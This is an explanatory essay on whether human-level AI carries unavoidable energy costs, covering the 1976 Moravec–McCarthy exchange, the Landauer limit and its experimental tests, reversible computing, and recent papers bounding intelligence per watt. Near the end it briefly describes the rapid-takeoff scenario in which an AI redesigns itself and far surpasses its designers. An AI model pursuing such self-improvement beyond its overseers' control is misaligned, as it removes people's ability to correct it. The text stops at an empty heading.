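# Does human-level intelligence carry an energy cost that machines cannot escape, or are a few simple principles all that is missing?

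## What did Moravec and McCarthy disagree about in 1976?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they can. Researchers have disagreed for half a century about what they need to build one. Some think they mostly need more computing power, because machines have to match the large amount of computing a brain does. Others think they mostly need ideas, and that anyone who understood intelligence well enough could write a program for it that runs on ordinary computers. A stronger version of the first view is that thinking at a human level may take a minimum amount of energy that no machine can avoid using, since brains and computers both turn energy into heat as they work. A stronger version of the second is that the missing ideas may be few and simple enough to fit in a short book.

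Two people at Stanford University wrote down the milder versions within three weeks of each other. Hans Moravec was a graduate student working on computer vision for a vehicle that had to steer around obstacles. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), dated 12 May, he argued that AI researchers were working with machines about a million times too weak. His adviser, John McCarthy, who had named the field twenty years earlier, replied in the one-page *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file dated 29 May. Neither man wrote down the stronger version that spring. Moravec did calculate the energy use of brains and computers, and he concluded that a machine could match a brain while using no more power.

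Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate of using energy, in watts; one watt is one joule per second. The "raw power" in Moravec's title instead means computing power, or how much a machine computes each second. Today this is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) that a machine does each second. Moravec counted bits per second in 1976 and instructions per second later, and no fixed rate converts either into FLOP/s. AI builders today also distinguish training, the computation that produces a model once, from inference, the computation that each later use of the model takes. When Moravec compares a computer with a brain, he compares what each takes to run, which corresponds to inference, and not what it took to produce the brain.

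### A million-fold gap

Moravec took animal evolution as a sign that intelligence is not so hard to construct. Vertebrates and molluscs diverged very early, yet both lines produced clever animals, such as the octopus among molluscs. Birds and mammals also reached similar abilities with different brain structures. He thought AI lacked computing power, which he compared to an aircraft's engine. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with too little power for the weight, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from.

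Moravec reached the factor of a million in two ways, one of them based on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as a camera with a million pixels that takes ten pictures a second. Neurons near the retina apply simple local operations, such as detecting an edge, and the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one of them. If the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, the visual system applies a thousand operations to each picture, or 10,000 every second. AI laboratories of the time mostly used the PDP-10, and the KA-10 model took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-pixel picture, even in tightly written machine code. That made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered the figure to 100,000 PDP-10s because a program need not apply every operation to every part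 of the picture.

The other route uses a general yardstick. Things that compute a lot, Moravec reasoned, change their state in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a rock is predictable and computes very little. Information theory has a measure of unpredictability. Suppose a system can go from its present state to any of N next states, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The information in that step, in bits, is

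CE = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and if the step to state i takes time tᵢ, the rate is

CP = −Σ (pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / tᵢ

When all N outcomes are equally likely and each takes time t, these simplify to log₂ N and (log₂ N)/t. Moravec called the two quantities "compute energy" and "compute power", by analogy with a battery. The names can mislead, since neither quantity is measured in joules or watts.

In Moravec's calculation, the KA-10 executes one of 2⁵ instructions each microsecond, on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. Moravec allowed for this by assuming that the order of the million instructions in a second never matters, which removes 18.5 million bits and leaves 8.5 million. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either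 firing or not and able to switch once per millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The brain's figure is nearly five million times the KA-10's, a ratio Moravec rounded to "about a million".

The rounding matters less than the assumptions, which Moravec called "not unassailable". He assumed that the brain computes with its neurons and their connections rather than with some more compact chemistry, that it uses the neurons reasonably efficiently, and that a neuron has only two states worth counting. He also pointed out that the comparison favours the brain, because he counted the brain's wiring as its program while the computer had to run general-purpose instructions. A processor of 100,000 devices that each switch in 100 nanoseconds would have a potential of a trillion bits per second if engineers could rewire it for every task, which is one-fortieth of the brain's figure. So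 most of the million-fold gap comes from using a machine that can run any program. Moravec defended the comparison by arguing that rewiring would also greatly increase the programming time.

Moravec expected falling prices to close the gap in computing power soon. The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought cheap microprocessors would speed up the decline for a while. He estimated that in about ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, and much of his essay describes a network for connecting them.

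### What the passage on thermodynamics calculates

Under the heading "Thermodynamic efficiency" Moravec asked how much energy a perfect device would need to produce information at these rates. At any temperature there is thermal noise, and a signal has to stand out above it. He put the minimum at Boltzmann's constant times the temperature for each bit, close to what physicists now call the Landauer limit. For a brain at 300 kelvin that is

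40 × 10¹² bits per second × 300 K × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ watts.

By his estimate, the brain actually uses about 40 watts, so it runs at roughly a hundred-millionth of the efficiency that physics allows. He then calculated the efficiency of computers and of single logic gates, the small circuits that make up computers. The table gives his results, along with joules per bit, calculated by dividing his figures.

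| Device | Bits per second | Power used | Joules per bit | Moravec's efficiency (1 = physical limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 4 × 10¹³ | 40 W | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ |
| KA-10 computer | 8.5 × 10⁶ | 10,000 W | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One standard (TTL) gate | 10⁸ | 0.001 W | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One superconducting (Josephson) gate | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁷ W | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The KA-10 as a whole was about a billion times less efficient than a brain. The table's last column suggests ten billion because Moravec rounded the brain's efficiency up and the computer's down. The difference was much smaller for individual components. Moravec wrote that a standard gate was only a hundred times less efficient than a neuron, but he had rounded the gate's efficiency down too, and his unrounded numbers give a factor of ten. A newer family of chips, integrated injection logic, was a hundred times more efficient than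 the standard gate, and he described it as on a par with neurons. The superconducting gate existed only in experiments. It needs cooling to 4 kelvin, and a refrigerator operating at room temperature would use a hundred times as much energy as the gate. Even with that energy included, the gate is far more efficient than the neuron in the table.

From this Moravec concluded that a million injection-logic gates, or ten thousand superconducting ones, together with a trillion bits of slower storage, could probably do what a human nervous system does on the same power or less. He named design as the obstacle, because nobody could work out within the next few years how to connect such an assembly. Although his essay is about raw power, in this passage Moravec holds that the parts are good enough and that people don't know how to arrange them, a position McCarthy could have agreed with.

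The calculation is rough because it compares a gate on its own with a neuron inside a working brain. Moravec's figures for the KA-10 show that efficiency can fall by a factor of a hundred million between a gate and a finished computer. His optimism therefore depends on finding an arrangement that keeps nearly all the gates doing useful work. He also had the constant slightly wrong. In *Intelligent Machines*, a revised version of the essay, Moravec (1977) multiplied it by the natural logarithm of 2, which lowers the brain's theoretical minimum to 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ watts but leaves the rounded efficiencies of the brain and the KA-10 unchanged.

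### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's two opening statements imply that more processing power might be neither sufficient nor necessary for human-level intelligence. He wrote that there was "no guarantee" that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision".

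McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec proposed. He could therefore have supported buying bigger machines, but he rejected the claim that progress was slow because researchers lacked them.

McCarthy also commented on the biology. He called it a fallacy to argue for neural nets because animals have them, since evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. He then wondered whether he had misread the passage and Moravec was only comparing nerves with hormones. He probably had, since the passage says that neurons allow a greater variety of signals than hormones do. He also noted that most of Moravec's two billion years of evolution apparently went into the lower levels of life, perhaps into single cells before sex evolved. He wanted evidence that squid communicate with their light displays, and he found the idea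 of a battle of wits between squid and sperm whales "far out". Contrary to Moravec, he thought that modern humans probably are the most intelligent animals individually.

Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that only the machinery was lacking. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued from Moravec's own figures. If one operation on a million-pixel picture takes 160 seconds and full vision takes a thousand operations, a PDP-10 should be able to fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10 model, the job should take 32,000 seconds, or one night. McCarthy's point was that if brute force solved vision, Moravec should be able to show it on a single picture.

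The argument is good, because a slow computer running the right program still gets the right answer, only late, so a shortage of speed alone cannot explain why nobody had the answer at all. The 1977 version contains something like a response. Moravec writes that his vehicle's vision program needed several minutes for each picture, and that he often had to process tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped. One test took hours, and an idea that slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100 would have stretched that to days or weeks, so he could not reasonably try it. On this account, researchers need computing power to discover the program, even if the finished program could run on less. But this does not show that the brute-force solutions were already known, a claim Moravec kept word for word.

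McCarthy's comments contain nothing about thermodynamics. He left the whole passage alone. Nor do they contain anything about the missing ideas being simple.

### Two Newtons and three Einsteins

McCarthy's opinion of the missing ideas comes from a memorandum he wrote a year before the exchange, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975). He wrote that intelligence is a mechanism and that people can understand any mechanism and implement it on a computer. But he thought doing this for intelligence would be extremely difficult, probably about as hard as designing an artificial animal in DNA that would have specified properties and breed true. He blamed the slow progress mainly on wrong ideas about method, which kept theorists from working on the right problems.

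Moravec (2004) recalled the same attitude in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. McCarthy held that existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed some theoretical breakthroughs, "humorously 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and has McCarthy asking for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Moravec was writing from memory almost thirty years later, so his numbers deserve no special trust, but in both versions McCarthy thinks AI is missing a handful of very great discoveries.

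In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". By then he had turned this into a general rule that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, the program's designers don't understand the mechanisms the task requires. His example was chess, where machines played at grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. Moravec would have called that a success, but McCarthy thought it showed that the programmers still didn't know how people play chess.

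### Four things that an energy cost could mean

The claim that human-level intelligence has inescapable thermodynamic requirements could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim about an energy cost is that physics sets a minimum energy for each operation. Moravec assumed this and used the minimum as his standard of comparison. But such a minimum applies to brains and machines alike, so it gives the brain no advantage.

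A much bolder claim is that no machine could do the brain's work with less energy. Moravec's numbers are evidence against this, since they put a factor of a hundred million between the brain and the limit, but that factor depends entirely on his two-state model of the neuron. The question is still in dispute. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell disagrees with the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about it, and usefully separates whether the brain is inefficient as hardware from whether the mind is inefficient as software. A machine with worse hardware than a brain could still use less energy for a given task if it ran a better program.

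Both of those claims concern running a mind. Producing one might take further work, which evolution and childhood have done for people and training would have to do for machines. Moravec's essay begins to address how much. The number of trials needed to find the best arrangement of parts rises exponentially with the number of parts, but evolution built in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. The effort then rises exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly in proportion to the number of stages. The result is less efficient than the ideal design but arrives far sooner. In an exchange printed in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), he estimated that natural intelligence took at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and said that engineers had already repeated much of that work.

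The last possibility is that chips might stop improving before machines match people, because of heat, manufacturing or money, while still very far from any physical minimum. In 1976 Moravec saw "no danger" of a slowdown in the foreseeable future. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he acknowledged that well-informed people in the semiconductor industry gave detailed reasons why the improvement had to end soon, but he was not persuaded. MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* reprints the passage.

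In his 1976 essay, Moravec affirms only one inescapable energy requirement, the physical minimum. His complaint was about the computers AI researchers had in their laboratories, and he expected it to be resolved within about a decade.

### Hardware that suffices and principles that are simple

McCarthy made two separate claims. The first, that existing hardware suffices, is about how much computation the best possible program needs. The second, that the principles are simple, is about how much there is to discover and write down. He made the first in 1976 and the second in a talk, *AI will be simple*, where he imagined a textbook that explains AI after 200 years of work. He said the hardest part to write would be the explanation of why nobody had thought of it 200 years before. His precedent was logic, where 150 years passed between Leibniz's invention of binary numbers and Boole's propositional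 calculus. This is consistent with the joke about the Einsteins, because an idea can be very hard to find and still look obvious afterwards.

Existing computers could be powerful enough for human-level AI even if it requires an enormous amount of code and knowledge rather than a few simple principles. In 2007 McCarthy described a minority who thought people could reach human-level AI by writing large numbers of ordinary programs and assembling vast collections of facts. Hanson had similarly argued against Moravec in 1998 that many AI researchers chose fields where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew, and that they attributed slow progress to the amount of knowledge someone had to encode.

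The principles could also be simple and the hardware far too small. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie describes spending months as a researcher at Oxford on clever, specialised designs, until in early 2021 a simple system beat them because it used far more computation in training. He then came across Moravec's 1976 essay and decided that it had been right all along. His story counts against McCarthy on hardware but tends to support him on simplicity.

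Moravec doubted both claims. At the end of his 1976 essay, he attacked influential people in AI who wanted to find the laws of intelligence the way a physicist finds laws of nature, and who expected building intelligent machines to be trivial after that. He thought the problems were ones of engineering, scale and complexity, and asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that humanlike programs might run on existing computers, as the traditionalists imagined, but said they might also need many times more computing power and be superhumanly difficult to devise.

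Later texts show that McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about whether a machine could reason like a person without all the processing that lies beneath conscious thought. In his talk, McCarthy said that AI is about making machines do things "that are really on the surface of our minds". Moravec told Hanson that skimming off this conscious surface was the "giant mistake" of McCarthy's generation, because most human cleverness is unconscious and takes a great deal of computation. He found the belief that existing computers were powerful enough plausible for reasoning but "preposterous" for seeing and hearing. McCarthy also had the most doubts about existing computers when it came to vision, which he qualified with a "perhaps" in 1976 and considered mainly separable from the rest of the problem.

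## How much energy must a computation use?

Moravec used thermal noise to derive his minimum of about kT per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Physicists now get almost the same number from a different argument. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat when it erases information, at least kT ln 2 for each erased bit. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, covers fewer computations than Moravec assumed, because it doesn't apply to computing that erases nothing.

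### Deriving the limit from a two-state memory

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the limit from the simplest possible memory, a particle that sits in one of two identical wells separated by a barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. The memory's entropy measures how many states it could be in. If both states are equally likely, the entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of states, or k ln 2.

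Now reset the memory to 0, using a procedure that works whichever well the particle starts in. Afterwards there is only one possible state, with entropy k ln 1 = 0. The reset has halved the number of possible states, and the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

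Q/T ≥ k ln 2, and so Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is

1.381 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 310 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Modern estimates put the brain's power at about 20 watts, half of Moravec's figure. That could power at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, but this limit doesn't show how many bits the brain actually erases. David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, accepted a similar calculation as a rough upper bound but expected the true number to be much lower, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

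The derivation assumes that the bit is unpredictable. If the memory certainly holds a 0 already, resetting it erases nothing and need not cost anything. A reset that sometimes fails is also cheaper. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which for a 95% success rate is 0.49 kT instead of 0.69 kT. The two wells have to be alike, too. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* includes a 2025 review of an experiment with asymmetrical wells in which erasure took less than kT ln 2.

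Ordinary computers erase information almost constantly, even when nobody tells them to delete anything. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so nobody can work out the inputs from that output. Landauer thought that most real computing would need many such steps, so its minimum energy would grow with the number of steps.

### A test with a single particle

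For fifty years nobody tested Landauer's limit, because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure directly. Bérut and Ciliberto's group made the first test with a glass bead and a laser, but the bead ended in the correct well at most about 95% of the time. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer achieved complete erasure in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014).

The experimenters put a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, in water. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located it, a computer calculated the force that a pair of wells would exert at that spot, and electrodes applied the force. The wells existed only in software, so the experimenters could reshape them. They set the barrier at 13 kT, high enough that the particle would almost never cross it unaided. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells to the right, raised the barrier and removed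 the tilt. The particle ended up in the right-hand well, wherever it had started. They calculated the work from the particle's recorded path and the known shape of the wells.

The work varied from one cycle to the next and sometimes fell below the limit, which the second law allows because it only constrains the average. The average fell as the cycles got slower, following

W/kT = W∞/kT + a/τ,

where W∞ is the work for an infinitely slow cycle and τ is the cycle's length in units of about 15 seconds, the time the particle takes to diffuse from one well to the other. Jun and his colleagues found W∞ = 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, against a predicted 0.69. They then repeated the procedure without the tilt, so that the particle ended in either well at random and the number of possible states stayed at two. This time W∞ was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, compatible with zero. The control is the more convincing half of the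 experiment, because it shows that the energy goes into reducing the number of states and not into moving the barrier.

These figures cover only the work done on the particle. In 15 seconds, the 5-milliwatt laser that lit it delivered more than 10¹⁹ times as much energy as the Landauer limit. The experiment supports the law but doesn't offer a practical way to build a memory that operates close to the limit.

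### Why real computers use much more

The same experiment shows that faster erasure uses more energy. The fitted value of a was 1.39, so a 15-second erasure took about 2.1 kT, three times the limit, and getting within 10% of the limit would take about five minutes. A smaller device could be much faster, but *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) notes that physicists have proved speed limits of this kind generally. If a system can only change state at a limited rate, finishing in finite time always wastes some energy.

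Storing a bit reliably requires a high energy barrier. In Bérut and colleagues' experiment, the bead jumped between wells about every 10 seconds when the barrier was 2.2 kT high, and about every 3,000 seconds when it was more than 8 kT. A chip has to hold billions of bits for much longer. The energy in the barrier isn't necessarily lost, since slowly lowering and raising it released no heat on average. But an ordinary circuit charges a wire to signal a 1 and drains it to signal a 0, turning the stored energy into heat each time.

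Longer wires take more energy to charge. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), the wires between transistors can account for most of the energy that a modern chip uses for switching. Brains have a similar problem. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) cites an estimate by Levy and Calvert that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

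Stochastic thermodynamics, the modern physics of small systems far from equilibrium, distinguishes heat that someone could in principle recover from heat that is lost for good. Condon and colleagues write

EP = Q − (S₀ − S₁),

where Q is the heat released and S₀ and S₁ are the computer's entropy before and after the step, all in units of one Landauer limit. The term in brackets is the Landauer cost. EP, the entropy production, is the irrecoverable part and can't be negative. They illustrate this with a particle in a cylinder. A piston that slowly pushes the particle into the bottom half erases a bit, and letting the piston slowly back out returns all the work. If the piston moves fast, some of the work is gone whatever anyone does next. So even an erasure can be reversible in the thermodynamic sense. In modern computers, they write, the irrecoverable part "vastly dwarfs" the Landauer cost.

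Some of this waste comes from hardware that doesn't fit its inputs. If an engineer tunes a device to erase evenly random bits with as little energy as possible, it will release kT ln 2 of heat for each bit even when every bit it receives is already 0, though erasing those bits need not use any energy. Physicists call this excess heat mismatch cost. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) applies the idea to fitting a straight line to data. As *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) explains, physicists can calculate a lower bound on the waste without knowing every detail of the hardware, and the method suits computers because they reuse the same parts on different inputs.

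Dividing a computer into parts can also waste energy. If two distant gates hold copies of the same random bit and one gate erases its copy, no information disappears from the computer as a whole. But the gate has no access to the other copy, so it must still release kT ln 2. The layout of a circuit can therefore greatly affect how much energy it wastes. Condon and colleagues compared two circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. One combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It is fast, but its entropy production grows in proportion to n. The other checks the bits one at a time. It is slow, but its entropy production stays below a constant however large n gets. The running answer is almost certainly 0 after the first few bits, so the later steps produce hardly any unpredictable results to erase.

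Estimates of how far real machines are from the Landauer limit depend on what people count. In 2014, Jun and colleagues estimated that a single switching operation used about 1,000 kT, roughly 1,400 times the limit. In 2020, Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that silicon computers were seven or eight orders of magnitude less efficient than the limit. Jun's figure is for a component and Wolpert's is for a whole computer, which probably explains most of the difference. The gap between Moravec's figures for gates and for the KA-10 computer was even larger.

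### Computing without erasing

In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that Landauer had been wrong to think computers must erase information in most of their steps. Any program can run reversibly, meaning that each state of the computer has only one possible predecessor. The computer keeps a record of everything it would otherwise have overwritten. After finishing, it copies the answer into blank memory and runs the whole calculation backwards. This clears the record without erasing any information, and leaves only the input and the answer.

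If a computer erases one bit at each step of a 10¹⁸-step calculation, it must release at least 0.003 joules of heat at body temperature. A reversible computer doing the same calculation on a 1,000-bit input has to erase only the input before it starts the next problem. That releases at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a minimum a million billion times smaller.

Saving this energy takes more memory and time. Bennett's original method may need as much memory as the calculation has steps, 10¹⁸ bits in this example. Later methods need less memory but more steps, and researchers still don't know whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one on both. The machine also needs something to push it forwards. If it relied on random thermal motion alone, a calculation of t steps would take about t² time, and even then the machine would probably not be showing its answer when someone looked. Bennett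 suggested using a small amount of energy, much less than kT ln 2, to push the machine forwards at each step. The total energy then grows with the number of steps again, but much more slowly.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who designs reversible computers at Sandia National Laboratories, knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve the trade-off between speed and wasted energy, though he didn't rule one out. He thought practical machines might take decades. He estimated that research on reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars in total, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

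Wolpert was much more sceptical in his own interview. A reversible computer has to return to its initial state before anyone can reuse it, and he argued that erasing the input and everything it had stored along the way would wipe out the savings. But Bennett's backward run removes the stored record without erasing it, so only the input is left to erase. Wolpert's objection holds for a single short step, where the input is most of what is stored, but weakens as the calculation gets longer.

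### What a whole program must cost

*Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2019) calculates the heat that running a complete program must release. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads a string of symbols as input and, if it halts, leaves another string as output. The paper relates the heat released to description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. A string's description length is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first billion digits of π have a small description length because a short program can generate them. A random string has no program much shorter than itself.

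The best design they found for a machine that turns input x into output y releases

Q(x) = kT ln 2 × K(x|y),

where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that can reconstruct x from y. Any design whose heat output a computer could predict does at best a constant amount better, although that constant may be large. So the heat depends on how much information about the input is missing from the output.

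For example, if the machine erases a random string of a billion bits and leaves a blank, it must use about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules at body temperature, while erasing the digits of π requires almost no energy. An engineer could build a device that erases one particular random string without producing heat, but its design would have to contain the string. In general, the K(x|y) bits have to appear either as heat or as complexity in the device or in the function it computes.

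The formula doesn't include running time. This undermines the intuitive argument that intelligence requires energy because hard thinking takes many steps and every step must use some. It also supports Wolpert's point that no computer can use less than the minimum energy for turning a given input into a given output, however reversible its steps. Frank is also right that an ordinary computer uses energy at every step, and that a reversible one could come much closer to the minimum.

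Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume ideal conditions that engineers don't have, such as the ability to apply any force to the machine. No computer can calculate K(x|y) in general, so if physical processes can only do what Turing machines can do, engineers could approach the best design but never build it. Every run that halts releases a finite amount of heat, but the average over the inputs that suit the machine best is infinite.

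### Attempts to bound intelligence itself

All these results start from a given computation. To use them to estimate how much energy intelligence requires, someone has to work out how much information an intelligent system must erase. Three recent papers try to do this, or at least propose measures that would let others try.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a score on a fixed list of tasks,

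I = Σ wᵢPᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of task i and Pᵢ is the performance on it, from 0 for failure to 1 for success. Perrier then assumes that I ≤ αN, where N is the number of irreversible bit operations and α is a constant. The energy used is F × N × kT ln 2, with F standing for the hardware's overhead. Over a time τ, the power needed per unit of intelligence is therefore at least

F kT ln 2 / (ατ).

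Nearly all of this argument depends on the assumption that intelligence needs irreversible operations. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning involves merging possible histories and overwriting memories. But a reversible version of a planning program gives the same answers, so it gets the same score, and the number of bits it must erase doesn't grow with the amount of planning. The inequality can hold for such a program only if α is very large, which makes the bound very weak.

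Perrier gives no value for α. If a perfect score takes 10²¹ erasures, the minimum energy at body temperature is about 3 joules, and if it takes a thousand, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The theorem is consistent with both, so it gives no numerical limit for machines. A second theorem relates intelligence per watt to the probability and complexity of changes in the system's state, but as printed it can't give a number either, because it adds a term divided by time to one that isn't. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

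Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, get further by measuring something narrower than intelligence. They propose separate measures for learning and control. For learning they use "epiplexity", the information about the environment that an agent's internal state contains. If Z describes the environment and W is the agent's state, the amount learned in an episode is

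ΔI = I(W after; Z | W before),

the number of bits by which the new state reduces uncertainty about Z beyond what the old state already did. Their inequality is

Q ≥ kT ln 2 × ΔI − TΔS,

where ΔS is the change in the learner's own entropy. If the learner reuses its memory and its entropy doesn't change overall, the last term is zero and each bit learned costs at least one Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin that allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. The proof also assumes that the learner is in contact with surroundings at a single temperature, that it learns about the environment only through its data, and that learner and data never change in the same instant.

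Takahashi and Hayashi prove that the assumption about reused memory is essential. If an agent is given blank memory and the energy used to blank it isn't counted, the agent can copy any amount of information about its environment into that memory while releasing arbitrarily little heat. The energy requirement returns when the memory fills up or when the energy used to blank it is counted.

They also give the example of two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They estimate that training took 2.9 × 10⁹ joules for the smaller model and 7.3 × 10⁹ for the larger. The smaller model needs 3.44 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) to encode a test text, and the larger needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, or about 0.1 bits for each extra joule of training. The theoretical maximum is more than 10²¹ times higher.

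The comparison is not quite fair, because the saving grows with the length of the test text. With a trillion tokens it would be 100 bits per joule, though the model would have learned nothing more. A safer calculation starts from how much the model can store. A billion parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, so even if every bit were new knowledge about the world, training would have yielded about 2 bits per joule, roughly 10²⁰ times below the maximum. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the shortfall to algorithms and engineering rather than to thermodynamics.

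Their measure of control is "empowerment", the largest amount of information an agent's actions can convey to its later observations. They consider it plausible that the Landauer limit sets the scale here too, but they don't prove it.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that both earlier papers leave out whether the agent's information is any use to it. He defines intelligence as an adaptive system's capacity, with limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. He measures useful structure as

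C = I(M; Z | H),

where M is the system's internal model, Z is the part of the future that matters for its survival or goals, and H is its record of past observations and actions. The efficiency of learning is the increase in C divided by the energy dissipated. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on efficiency, so Djordjevic measures its ability separately, by how often it succeeds across environments.

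His paper contains only one physical inequality, which Still and colleagues proved in 2012. According to this inequality, a system dissipates at least kT of energy for roughly every 1.44 bits of information it stores that don't help to predict the future. The minimum is zero for a system that stores only useful information, so the inequality doesn't set a minimum energy for intelligence.

Djordjevic calculates efficiencies for three imaginary agents that see two random bits, one of which determines the right action. He scores each agent by the useful bits it gains per erasure. An agent that learns the rule gains one useful bit for 16 erasures, so it scores 1/16. An agent that memorises every combination needs 24 erasures to gain that bit, and one that memorises the irrelevant bit scores zero. These scores aren't measurements of any machine, because he assumes the number of erasures and that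 each uses the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. He says how to measure useful structure in general is still an open problem.

Of the three papers, only Takahashi and Hayashi's gives a number that people can compare with a real system, and today's machines are far from it. The number is a lower limit on the energy a system needs to learn one bit, but it doesn't establish how many bits human-level intelligence takes.

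### Do brains and machines face different limits?

These laws apply equally to brains and machines. Their formulas contain temperature, entropy, information and time, and Perrier's also contains constants that describe the design, but none has a term for what the computer is made of. A chip at 350 kelvin has a Landauer limit 13% higher than a brain's, which is trivial next to the inefficiencies above. Cooling a machine below room temperature doesn't reduce the minimum total energy. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but even a perfect refrigerator uses energy to pump the heat into a 300-kelvin room, and adding that energy brings the total to exactly the 300-kelvin limit.

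In practice, speed, reliability and communication also require energy in both brains and chips, though the amounts may differ. If anything, engineers have options that biology doesn't seem to use. Frank told Open Philanthropy that a reversible computer can use inertia to send signals at the speed of light with very little energy loss, whereas the brain relies on diffusion. He thought some slow chemical processes in the brain might be nearly reversible, but that most biological signalling wastes a lot of energy, and he saw no evidence that organisms do anything like reversible computing.

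## Is the brain already near the physical limit?

By Moravec's figures, the brain is a factor of a hundred million away from the physical limit. Jacob Cannell thinks the gap is only about a factor of ten for an ordinary computer of the brain's size. They disagree mostly because Moravec counted neurons, each either firing or not, while Cannell counts synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Cannell treats each synapse as a small device that multiplies.

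The answer matters to Cannell because it affects how quickly AI might improve after machines match people. Some people who worry about AI expect a rapid takeoff, in which a machine about as clever as its designers redesigns itself and soon far surpasses them. If the brain is a million times less efficient than a machine could be, hardware could still improve by a factor of a million after machines match the brain. Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at the normal rate of progress in chips, though clever machines might do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, most of the possible improvement will have happened by the time machines match it, and he expects a slower takeoff.

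### Cannell's energy budget

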